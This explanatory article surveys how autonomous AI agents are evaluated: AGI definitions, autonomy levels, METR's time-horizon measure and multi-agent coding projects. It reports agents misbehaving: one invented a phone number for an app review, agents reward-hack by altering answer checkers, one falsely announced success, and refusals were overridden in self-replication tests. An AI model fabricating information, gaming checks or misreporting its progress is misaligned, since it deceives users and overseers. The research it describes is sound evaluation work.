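# How autonomous AI agents are evaluated when they work with little supervision

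## Why researchers study what agents do instead of whether AGI has arrived

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses a series of actions that other software carries out. Since 2025, companies, universities and small independent groups have been giving agents whole jobs, such as running an office shop, writing a compiler or getting a phone app into Apple's App Store. They leave the agent largely alone for hours or weeks, then read the record of what it did. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes ten such experiments.

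Researchers can evaluate autonomous agents without deciding whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI that matches people across most or all cognitive work, has arrived. People debate that question vigorously, but many researchers have avoided it.

### What an agent is

Suppose someone asks an agent to find the unpaid invoices in a folder and save a list of them. The model can't open the folder itself, because it only takes in messages and produces replies. The rest of the program, which researchers call the scaffold or harness, carries out the actions. The scaffold first sends the model a message containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools (list a folder, open a file, run code, write a file) and the user's request. The model's reply contains a request for the folder's contents, in a format the scaffold recognises. The scaffold runs that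 command, adds the forty file names to the end of the message and sends it all back. The model then writes a short program to search every file for a payment date. The scaffold runs it and returns the output, which includes an error because three invoices are in a format the search program can't read. The model's next reply contains a request for a converter. This cycle repeats until the model sends a reply with no tool request, which the scaffold treats as the end of the job. In longer experiments, the scaffold often sends a prompt to continue instead.

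By default, the model retains nothing between calls, so the scaffold has to resend any earlier information it needs, in a message of limited length. Developers therefore have to give the agent a memory, usually by letting it keep notes in files or by summarizing the older part of the message. Agents can still lose track of information. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent publish a phone app, and it succeeded, but a person had to step in once because it had lost track of where certain credentials were.

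*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as a compound software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in an environment. The word "compound" is important because what an agent can do depends on the whole system, and the same model may do much more or less in a different scaffold.

### The argument over AGI

Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in a 1997 paper. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recount this history in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* and quote the book's definition, which required both "autonomous self-control" and the ability to learn to solve new problems. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI by economic performance, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Both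 definitions include autonomy, but the best-known academic argument that AGI is already here omits it.

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), starts from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They drop requirements that no individual person meets, such as perfection or mastery of every field, and judge what remains by accumulating evidence. Erika Johnson, in the University of California's account of the comment, describes three tiers of this evidence. On the lowest tier, a system can hold an adequate conversation. On the middle tier, it performs at olympiad gold-medal level and solves doctoral problems in several fields. On the top tier, it makes revolutionary discoveries, which hardly any human does. Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that current models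 have reached the lower two tiers, and that people credit one another with general intelligence on much less evidence.

The authors discuss autonomy only briefly. They concede that models do not form independent goals or start work unprompted, but argue that an oracle that replies only when consulted could still be intelligent. Some readers who commented on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy blog, found this answer inadequate. Will Conner suggested that general intelligence may require a system to form new goals when its situation changes, in which case the oracle example would not meet the objection. Daniel Story noticed that the definition shifts, because the authors measure AGI by what humans can do but then dismiss the demand for a body as a bias in favour of humans.

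Replies in *Nature* denied the comment's conclusion. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objected to comparing people and models by their outputs. Vannacci thinks statistical prediction of the next piece of text is enough to explain a language model's seemingly intelligent behaviour, whereas nobody has a rival explanation for intelligent behaviour in a person. It is hard to see what behaviour could meet this standard, since every machine works by some mechanism its builders gave it. Researchers also dispute how much the known mechanism explains. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the comment, says in Johnson's account that "we do not understand why we were successful".

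In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of another *Nature* reply, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make the testable objection that Chen and colleagues mistake high scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks, usually graded automatically) for real-world flexibility. Their best evidence is a comparison in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin, models tended to give confident ratings while people tended to hold back.

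Other parts of the reply now look outdated. It played down AI's mathematics as fast recombination of known techniques and said that models struggle with long chains of reasoning. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could work for days across several lines of work and produce proofs that a computer can check, according to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. That was Astra at its best, though. The length of task it could manage fell from 12 hours to 70 minutes when testers required an 80% success rate instead of 50%, so the complaint about reliability has held up fairly well.

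### Dropping the word, or repairing it

Some critics would rather stop asking whether AGI has arrived. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. One is an "illusion of consensus", in which everybody uses the term but few mean the same thing by it. Another is "generality debt", which means putting off decisions about what a system is for by promising that it will be general. Their most concrete worry is that such a loosely specified goal leads to bad science, with experiments whose claims nobody can refute. They want researchers to name specific goals, pursue several at once and let more kinds of people choose them.

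Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that a useful definition of AGI sets a feasible goal, is consistent with itself and gives researchers a way to assess progress. They reject all seven definitions in their table, most often as inconsistent, because human abilities are not general. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is good at chess compared with other humans, but software beats him easily. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have answered that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and the dispute does seem to be partly about what "general" means. Somebody who wants AI to match the human range can accept that the range is narrow and keep most of their position. The objection about assessment is stronger, because checking OpenAI's definition would require comparing a system with people on an ever-growing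 list of jobs. Goldfeder and colleagues propose aiming instead for AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important humans do, but somebody would still have to decide what is important.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about forecasting AI, tries to avoid the term "AGI" because it "practically begs to be watered down". In January 2026, Cotra responded to the claim that Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's then-new model, was basically AGI by pointing out that it could not yet run a vending machine at a profit. Cotra's own milestone is a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems that, with the chips, power stations and robots they depend on, could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, and expects many people who say AGI is already here to find that view crazy. Asking about this milestone can reveal a disagreement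 about the future that would stay hidden if both people just said "AGI".

The best argument for keeping the term AGI is that researchers can make it measurable. Burnell and colleagues, a Google DeepMind group that includes Legg, divide cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Testers would give the same private tasks to a system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then profile the system by the share of adults it beats on each faculty. A system that falls below the human median on even one faculty will probably struggle with some things that most people manage. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues had already tried something similar in 2025 in *A Definition of AGI*, with ten equally weighted domains and a well-educated adult as the standard. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. Both models are old now, but the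 exercise produced a scale and identified a specific weakness in long-term memory storage, two things critics say the term cannot do.

Legg has also put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50% and expected full AGI to follow three to six years later. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI would cover the whole human range, including producing new scientific theories and symphonies. Under the test Legg proposes, a system must pass all the typical tasks, and teams of people with full access to it must then search for months without finding a weak point.

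A forecast is more useful if it comes with a test that could show it was wrong. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, contrasts two other forecasts. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an investor's annual survey, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so nobody will know how to score the prediction. A panel of experts and experienced forecasters defined AGI as a system that beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the human cost, and gave a median date of 2050. Legg's date and the panel's are more than twenty years apart, but they need not conflict because they refer to different kinds of system.

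Burnell and colleagues also acknowledge that their profile would show what a system can do but not what it tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks or how it treats people. The profile would not replace testing a system in the setting where it is meant to be used, and they call such testing "absolutely critical".

### One record, two verdicts

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He gave no definition. Much of the excitement concerned ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an agent must work out the goal in unfamiliar environments without instructions. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, the organisation behind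 the test, produced both scores. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) reports that ARC Prize called Astra an important advance but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

Two people could read every move of those runs, agree about all of it, and still disagree about whether Astra is AGI. One who accepts François Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring new skills would be inclined to say yes, because Astra needed fewer actions than the median human. One who follows OpenAI's charter and judges by performance at work would say no, because 吴 lists scores of 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test close to real office procedures, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of complex professional tasks. Neither would be mistaken about Astra, and no further experiment on it would settle their disagreement, because they define AGI differently.

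People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived could have a more useful argument about the 37-point gap between the two scaffolds, or about why a system that masters unfamiliar puzzles has trouble with office procedures. Those questions concern what agents can do. Researchers also study how agents behave, because an agent can reach its goal by bad means. The agent that published the phone app, for example, made up a telephone number for Apple's review. Researchers also want to know how agents change over the weeks of a single run and from one generation of models to the next. People on either side of the AGI dispute can work on all these questions and check one another's answers against the same records.

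### How much freedom an agent gets

All these questions are hardest to answer when nobody is guiding the agent, so it matters what "on its own" means. Feng and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy by the role each leaves to the user. They illustrate the levels with one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, and keep the model and tools the same throughout.

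| Level | User's role | What happens to the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on demand and completes lines of code. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. They divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works for long stretches, asking the user for preferences and feedback. The user can pause it and request changes but cannot take over. |
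| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and stops only for obstacles and consequential steps, such as a login or the format of the final report. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read its activity log and press an emergency off-switch. |

Under minimal supervision, people act as observers. They set up the environment and perhaps a goal, but do not approve or steer individual steps. Experimenters often keep one part of the approver's role, which is to clear obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a web page that requires proof of being human. They should record each intervention because it weakens the claim that the agent managed without help.

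Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice that developers make, so the table does not rank agents by ability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must ask before every action, while one that can only use a calculator has a lot if it runs unattended in the background all day. An earlier scheme from Google DeepMind ties higher autonomy to progress towards AGI, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions. The DeepMind role names describe the AI, whereas those in the table describe the user. "AI as a consultant" is therefore a fairly passive system, while an agent whose user is a consultant does most of the work.

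This difference matters for safety tests. Suppose one agent earns money unaided and another fails only because it has to wait for someone to click "approve". A pass-or-fail test of unaided earning would rate the first as dangerous and the second as safe, even though the second lacks only that approval. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" instead. Testers first run the agent with no help. If it misses the required success rate, they allow approvals, then consultation, and so on down the table until it passes, and they record the least help it needed. Feng and colleagues present this as a way to assign an autonomy level, but it is closer to a measure of ability, because it shows how far the agent can get alone, regardless of how much freedom its developers later give it. In *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, Presgraves (2026) tries to score something different again, acting with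 no instruction at all, but Presgraves was the only rater and developed the system that scored highest.

### Five kinds of evaluation

Kapoor and colleagues place evaluations on a gradient from simple to laborious. The simplest is the single-turn question-and-answer test, in which the model answers a question and a program or a person marks the answer. Open-ended chat comes next, where graders judge a conversation. The third kind is the agent benchmark scored only on outcomes. An agent works with tools inside a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, and a grader checks the end state, for instance whether the repaired software now passes its tests. The fourth kind adds log analysis, so somebody also examines how the agent got there and can catch a pass obtained by cheating. This kind includes the research group METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task an agent can finish. The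 most laborious kind is the open-world evaluation, which uses one or a few long, realistic tasks that researchers judge mainly by reading the logs.

Benchmark scores can mislead in both directions. A task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train on, so a model may improve at the test without improving at the job. An agent may also fail a benchmark task it could have done because it hit a limit on requests or a badly made button. Anthropic's experiment in building a C compiler cost about $20,000, and nobody will spend that several hundred times over to get an average. A single well-funded attempt, with a person on hand to clear irrelevant obstacles, gives earlier warning of what agents may soon do routinely, but little evidence of how often they would succeed.

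To decide whether a test counts as open-world, Kapoor and colleagues look at five dimensions:

1. Openness: whether the agent deals with live users, services or platforms, or stays in a sandbox.
2. Complexity and duration: whether the task would take a person days or weeks and has many steps that depend on one another.
3. Number of tasks: whether there are few enough for close inspection.
4. Human intervention: whether people may help with obstacles incidental to the ability under test.
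5. Method of evaluation: whether the findings rest on close study of the logs or on a single aggregate score.

No single dimension determines whether an evaluation counts as open-world, and the same tasks can fall at different points on the gradient. OpenAI designed GDPval, a benchmark of long professional tasks, for expert human graders, which brings it near the open-world end, but a popular version with automatic grading works much more like an ordinary benchmark that scores only outcomes. The compiler experiment and *Claude Plays Pokémon*, in which a model plays through a video game, both took place in sandboxes. Kapoor and colleagues still count them as open-world because each was a single long task with human intervention and a qualitative reading of the results. They exclude Anthropic's use of agents to find security flaws in the Firefox browser because, although the setting was entirely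 real, the main purpose was to ship fixes rather than to find out what the agents could do.

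## METR's measure of how long a task an agent can finish alone

METR, a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI systems, publishes one of the most widely quoted measures of autonomous agents, the time horizon. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can finish without help 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In November 2026, METR estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours.

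METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures task difficulty. People often misread it as the length of time an agent can keep working by itself. Agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent may need only a few hours for a task that takes a person 27 hours.

### Origins in tests of self-copying

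METR, whose name was then ARC Evals, first wanted to know whether agents could survive and spread without human help. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, called this "autonomous replication and adaptation". An agent capable of it could make money, buy computing power, install itself on new machines and change its strategy when one failed. They built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude models and gave them 12 tasks that should have been easier than doing all this in the wild. One of the easiest was to find a password in a file system, and one of the hardest was to obtain a student's university login with a phishing email. (The student had agreed to take part, and the researchers intercepted the emails.)

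The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In one attempt at the phishing task, an agent took more than a hundred actions but researched a different person with the same name as the target. The researchers rarely intervened, except to keep the tests safe, repair faulty tools and override refusals. When a model refused a step, they replaced the refusal with a promise to make a plan, because they were testing ability rather than willingness.

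The researchers marked each attempt as complete, partially complete or not complete. From these marks they could tell that the agents were far from copying themselves in the wild, but they had no scale for measuring how far. Comparing agents with people provided a scale. In *RE-Bench* (2024), Wijk, Lin and colleagues gave agents and 61 human experts the same seven machine-learning problems. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per problem. The experts scored slightly higher than the agents with eight hours, and twice as high with 32 hours spread over several attempts. A few months later, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR used human working time as the unit of measurement.

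### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with self-contained tasks whose results a program can check. Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each task has to be one connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. A more typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which every fix exposes another bug.

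METR then pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to a very slow attempt than an ordinary average. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

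METR then chooses a scaffold for the agent, adjusts it using a small set of practice tasks, and runs the agent six times on each task in a larger, separate set. The agent works alone until it finishes or reaches a limit on time or on the amount of text it can process.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results. It relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the time the task takes a person:

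p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's time horizon and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 1/2, so h is the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. Because the formula uses the logarithm of task length, each doubling lowers the agent's odds of success by the same factor, whether from one hour to two or from ten hours to twenty.

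Take an agent with a 27-hour horizon and suppose that its slope is 0.6. This slope is only illustrative. To find the 80% horizon, set p to 0.8 and rearrange:

log₂ h − log₂ t = ln(0.8 / 0.2) / β = 1.386 / 0.6 = 2.31

The task length therefore has to halve 2.31 times from 27 hours, which gives 27 / 2^2.31, or about 5.4 hours. The same curve gives the other values in this table.

| Time the task takes a person | Predicted chance of success |
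|---|---|
| 54 hours | 35% |
| 27 hours | 50% |
| 13.5 hours | 65% |
| 5.4 hours | 80% |
| 8 minutes | 99% |

The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon because an 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, and halving the task's length multiplies the odds by only about 1.8. Going from even odds to four to one therefore takes more than two halvings. The drop reported for GPT-6 Astra, from 12 hours at 50% to 70 minutes at 80%, is even larger. It would correspond to a slope of about 0.41. At that slope, an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of 2.6 hours.

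Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is an arbitrary level and that a graph built on it does not address reliability. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, so it expects the same at higher levels. Measuring a 99% horizon directly would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the result. METR's reply is a good defence of the growth rate, but it doesn't help somebody who needs an agent to be right nearly every time. On the illustrative curve, that person can rely on the agent only for tasks that take a human up to eight minutes.

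An agent with a 50% chance of success at a given task length may still succeed or fail consistently on individual tasks of that length. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its chance of success therefore depended largely on which task it got, and retrying would not have helped with the tasks it always failed.

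### The November 2026 results

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The 27-hour figure comes from new, harder tasks that still have checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes this kind of result as "about a full working week", but 27 hours is closer to three and a half eight-hour days.

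Models also usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. This is a large change from 2024, when experts overtook agents once both had a full working day.

Models did worse on tasks that depended on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives two examples. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at this sort of work, though. METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". METR has too few judgement tasks to give a doubling time for them.

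In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour. Going from one hour to 27 takes about 4.75 doublings, which over 20 months is one doubling every 4.2 months. Doubling every 3.6 months would have produced a horizon of about 47 hours. The difference doesn't show that METR made a mistake, because a trend fitted to many models need not pass through any two of them. The comparison is also rough because the one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks.

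Most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so the strongest models were failing fewer and fewer of them, and METR had to change the tasks. Tasks that take people the same amount of time can still differ in how hard they are for an AI. The horizon will therefore rise without any improvement in the models if the new long tasks suit current models better than the old ones did, and fall if they suit them worse.

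The obvious check is to run the same models on both sets. METR did this with 14 models for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an earlier expansion of the task set, and most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. It left out 19 others because they were no longer available, would not work with the new software without major changes, or were too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. The check is harder to repeat with much longer tasks, because a model with a one-hour horizon would fail nearly all of them, leaving little to compare.

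The evidence that progress has sped up is stronger than the evidence for any particular horizon. From 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled a little less than twice a year. After the January 2026 update, *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and learn from their scores, would by then take up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so fast. The November results show no slowdown yet.

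### Tidy tasks and messy jobs

METR and its critics agree that the tasks are tidier than most work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in METR's analysis succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half of the tasks. METR itself says that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic test. Code that passes every test may still need changes before a colleague would accept it.

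The tasks also cover a narrow range of work. METR replies that it found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with different horizon lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. An agent with a 27-hour horizon in software could therefore have a horizon of minutes in another field.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this is already true of AI companies' own work. Naam used data OpenAI and Google had published about their employees' use of agents. Faisal reports that the resulting horizons at 80% success were about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google. Naam says estimates based on METR's graph are 33 and 41 times as long.

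The longer figures in that comparison are Naam's estimates, based on the models' scores on an index of many benchmarks, not METR's measurements. Some of the employees' tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam takes up in an addendum. If a fifth were, even a perfect agent could not complete more than 80% of them. Still, these problems probably don't explain the whole gap. The 5.4 hours from the worked example is about twenty times OpenAI's 16 minutes, and OpenAI reported that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original set. The gap matters a lot for predicting how much work agents will take over.

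### Whose working time counts

People finish a task faster when they already know the project. METR's contractors start each task without that knowledge, so METR thinks its times are probably too long for an expert who does similar work every day. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours.

Another error instead makes the models' horizons too short. METR averages only the successful human attempts, which leaves out people who worked for hours and failed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler also found that if all the human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon would then be anywhere from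 about 12 to 62 hours.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. This makes sense because if every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. An error that affects long tasks more than short ones could change the trend. For example, stronger people may have done the harder tasks, which would make METR's time estimates for those tasks too low. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

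*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions the assumption that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Fithian reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems using a flexible curve instead of METR's straight line. For tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, human time had almost no relation to how hard the task was for AI. Outside that range, the relation was close to METR's line. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This casts more doubt on the early part of METR's trend than on the recent part, since the leading models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025.

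### Runs that cheat

An agent can pass a task without doing it, for instance by changing the program that checks the answer. METR uses language models, keyword searches and human readers to look for this behavior, called reward hacking. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the runs' scores. An AI review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

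An agent's measured success rate can depend heavily on how testers score runs in which it cheats. Suppose an agent attempts a task ten times, passing honestly four times, cheating three times and failing three times. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as a pass, 40% if it counts as a failure and 57% if the testers discard those runs. None of these is clearly the agent's true ability, because it might have been able to complete the task honestly in the runs where it cheated. Counting cheating as failure seems the best default, since a user who wanted the work done didn't get it. But the time horizon then partly measures whether an agent cheats, so a less honest model can look less capable than it is.

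### The top of the scale

The longest horizons are the least certain. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, gives Claude Opus 4.5's horizon as 4 hours and 50 minutes. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours, but with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written after joining METR, explains that the task set had few very long tasks and that the human completion times for many of them were guesses. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

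The raw results are easier to interpret than the 12-hour figure. METR's task set included 19 tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. This is strong evidence that it could do some day-long tasks, even if the 12-hour estimate is off.

Timing more people on longer tasks would help, but *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. METR's new set does include longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of its human times are estimates. The 27-hour figure therefore depends largely on judgements about how long people would take.

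Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to predict progress at this end of the scale. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, but after seeing Opus 4.6, Cotra raised it to more than 100 hours, if anybody could measure it. METR reported 27 hours in November, which is much closer to the first guess, although the change of tasks weakens this comparison too.

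Cotra also wonders whether the idea of a time horizon stops being meaningful for tasks that take weeks. Several people can't usefully split the work of debugging one failed test, because each step depends on the last. But on a month-long project, one person can build the checkout page of an online shop while another builds the stock list. If most long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, agents that can each reliably do 80 hours of work might keep making progress on a project of any size, with some dividing up the work and others carrying it out.

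Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a project also rely on an unwritten shared understanding of the whole. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough that nobody needs that understanding might take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, which would distinguish tasks that take a long time even with many people from tasks that can be finished quickly by dividing the work. Cotra thought agents had already passed 100 hours by March 2026 on some very precisely specified projects, such as writing a C compiler.

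## Software built and published by agents over days and weeks

An agent that works for two weeks makes many mistakes, and under minimal supervision nobody points them out. In software development, automated checks may be able to substitute for a supervisor, because they can cover much of the work. Three software projects and a mathematical proof, all from 2026, give some idea of how well this works.

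### A C compiler supervised by tests

A compiler translates code that people write into instructions a processor can run. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an attempt at Anthropic to have agents write a compiler for the C programming language from scratch. It had to be able to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked on it for two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000.

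The scaffold was a loop. Whenever an agent ended its session, the loop started a new one with the same instructions to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of them and continue until the compiler was perfect. The new session had no memory of the old one, so the agents kept progress notes alongside the code in a shared repository. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file named after the task. If a second agent tried to claim the same task, the version-control software rejected the claim. No agent was in charge, and the agents had no other way to communicate.

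Carlini put most of the effort into the tests and didn't direct individual steps. The tests showed an agent what was still broken and whether its latest change had helped. Carlini warns that such tests have to be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem. When the agents kept making the same kind of mistake, Carlini wrote a test to catch it. Late in the project, the agents often broke old features while adding new ones, so Carlini added stricter checks on every change.

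The tests also had to suit a language model. They printed only a few lines, since pages of output would have crowded out more useful information. Claude can't tell the time and would run tests for hours, so a quick option ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent's sample stayed the same between runs, so it could quickly see if it had broken something, but samples differed between agents so that together they still covered everything.

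This worked well as long as there were many separate tests to fix, because each agent could take a different one. The work stalled when the agents reached the Linux kernel, which is one enormous job. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

Carlini got them moving again with GCC, an established compiler. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random remainder with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the agents' compiler had handled its share correctly. If it didn't, the test could hand some of those files back to GCC and try again. With one faulty file among 100, about seven rounds of halving would find it. Each agent could now work on a different bug in a different file. (Some pairs of files failed only in combination, and finding those took a further technique.)

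The compiler has 100,000 lines and can build Linux for three families of processor. It passes 99% of most compiler test suites and can compile the video game *Doom*. However, it relies on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, because the code for that step must fit in 32 kilobytes and the agents' version took up more than 60. The compiler's own assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, were still buggy. Even with every optimisation switched on, its code is less efficient than GCC's with every optimisation switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked.

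Kapoor and colleagues report that enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics compared the result with what a competent compiler engineer would produce. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler toolkit LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. The enthusiasts' and critics' views are compatible, because the enthusiasts were judging what agents can do and the critics whether anybody should use the compiler. Passing tests is weak evidence that a compiler is worth using. Carlini had tried the same project with the previous model, Opus 4.5, whose compiler passed large test suites but could not compile a single large real program.

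### A browser from two thousand agents

Wilson Lin, an engineer at the AI coding tool company Cursor, gave agents the bigger job of building a web browser from scratch. Lin began with one agent and kept telling it to continue. Lin recounts in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the agent lost track of what it was doing and often announced success when it was nowhere near finished.

Lin then tried a group of agents with equal status that claimed tasks in a shared file, much as Carlini's agents did. Agents failed to release their claims, and 20 of them completed no more work than one to three would have. They also avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes, because no agent was responsible for the browser as a whole.

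The design that worked was a hierarchy. A root planner, which wrote no code, was responsible for the whole project. It could hand one area, such as the rules that govern a page's appearance, to a subplanner, which could divide that area again. At the bottom, each worker completed one task in its own copy of the code, unaware of the other agents. It then sent the planner a report on what it had done and any concerns, which the planner used to decide what to do next.

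Cursor ran this system for about a week with GPT-5.2 agents. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents wrote more than a million lines of code and used "trillions of tokens", the fragments of text that models process. That is roughly a thousand times as many tokens as the compiler took, or more, though Lin gives no price. Lin told Willison (2026), in the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak, with around 300 on each machine. People could not steer the agents during a run, only stop it and change the instructions for the next one.

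*Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (emsh.cat, 2026), an early outside review of the code, reported failing automatic checks, dozens of compiler errors and recent changes that had been merged despite failing the checks. Three days later the project had build instructions, and Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, got it running. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from unstyled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. In Lin's own demonstration, Wikipedia and CNN were usable but slow. JavaScript, the language that makes most modern sites interactive, did not work because an agent had switched it off while others were still building support for it.

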